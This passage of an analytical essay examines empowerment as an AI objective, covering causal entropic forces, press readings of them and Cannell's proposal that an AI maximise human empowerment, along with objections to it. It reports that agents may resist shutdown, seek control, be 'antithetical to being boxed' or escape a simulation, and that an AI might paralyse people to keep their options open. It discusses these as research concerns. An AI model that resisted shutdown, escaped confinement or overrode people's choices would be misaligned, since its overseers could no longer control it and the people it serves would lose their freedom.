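The paper accepts that agents that treat empowerment as zero-sum may restrict others for short-term gain. It describes this as "frequently maladaptive" in open-ended worlds, where cooperation can give everyone more possible futures, but doesn't calculate how often. It leaves comparing competitive and cooperative settings to future work. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent motivated to survive might resist shutdown, though they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

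### Two readings of causal entropic forces

Journalists drew opposite lessons from Wissner-Gross and Freer's 2013 paper. Inside Science reported that intelligence comes from an impulse to seize control of future events, and called this "the exact opposite of the classic science-fiction scenario" in which machines become intelligent and then decide to take over. io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, named after the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, used the same idea to explain how a world-dominating AI might arise.

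Wissner-Gross told io9 that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of the world, and that AIs may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed" (confined). In an early simulation, an agent on a pogo stick discovered a pattern of pushing up and down that broke the simulation. Wissner-Gross compared this to an AI trying to escape.

An agent that becomes intelligent by seeking control would presumably still seek control afterward and be better able to get it, so reversing the order of events doesn't make them safer.

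When asked whether such an AI would be friendly, Wissner-Gross said there was no universal answer yet. He gave the discouraging example of automated trading systems, which compete for scarce resources and seem indifferent to the human economy. His other example was the string puzzle, in which the two disks cooperate. He said cooperation should emerge by itself if it yields more future possibilities than competition does. The numbered argument depends on whether that condition holds. The string puzzle can't show how often it does, because the disks have nothing to compete for.

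### Giving the power to people instead

Jacob Cannell proposed on the forum LessWrong that an AI should optimize human empowerment instead of its own. He reasoned that people will need power to get whatever they want in the long run, so the AI doesn't have to learn all their values.

Cannell gives the reasoning in a discussion under *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a post that responds to the proposal. If a person's goals amount to a sum of future benefits, with later ones counting for less, then the best plan for almost any such goal comes closer to maximizing future options as the discount on later benefits shrinks. With no discount, every agent would have the same plan, to "take control of the universe". The proposal therefore has to make the AI carry out that plan on people's behalf, because a selfish AI would carry it out for itself.

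One objection Cannell discusses is that people are partly altruistic, so maximizing one person's control would not give that person what they want. Cannell suggests modeling a person's goals as a weighted mixture of other people's, or empowering every agent according to how strong the evidence is that it is an agent.

People also care about the near future, where the reasoning about long-term plans doesn't apply. Cannell replies that short-term desires are the easiest to learn directly, so an AI could learn those and use empowerment for the rest. The AI would still need to know how much long-term power a person would give up for a good dinner. The same problem made Du and colleagues' copilot hover instead of landing.

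The remaining objection is that an AI has to serve many people at once. Cannell hopes that empowering all agents broadly will help, but allows that combining their interests may still be a problem. It is still a problem, because the AI can use evidence that someone is an agent to decide whom to count, but not to decide whether it may shut one person in a hallway to free another.

The theorems also don't fully support the claim that long-term goals converge on power. At the fork in the road, 6 of the 24 goals favor the left-hand path, and an assistant that always steered people to the right-hand path would fail anyone who had one of those goals. If power can't rank every pair of options, maximizing it will also give no guidance on some choices.

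*Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* raises the further worry that an AI might paralyze people to preserve their potential, or forbid choices it considers worse, such as going to live alone in the mountains. A defender could answer that an AI that truly empowers people would also give them the power to refuse its help. But an ordinary empowerment measure would still count moving to the mountains for good as a loss, because it reduces a person's options, as having a child does.

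The post proposes instead maximizing the diversity of states in the universe over its whole history. It predicts that this would protect ecosystems because they keep producing new kinds of things. This objective avoids favoring any one person's power. But diversity, like entropy, does not distinguish good states from bad ones, so a designer would still have to specify which states are worth having.
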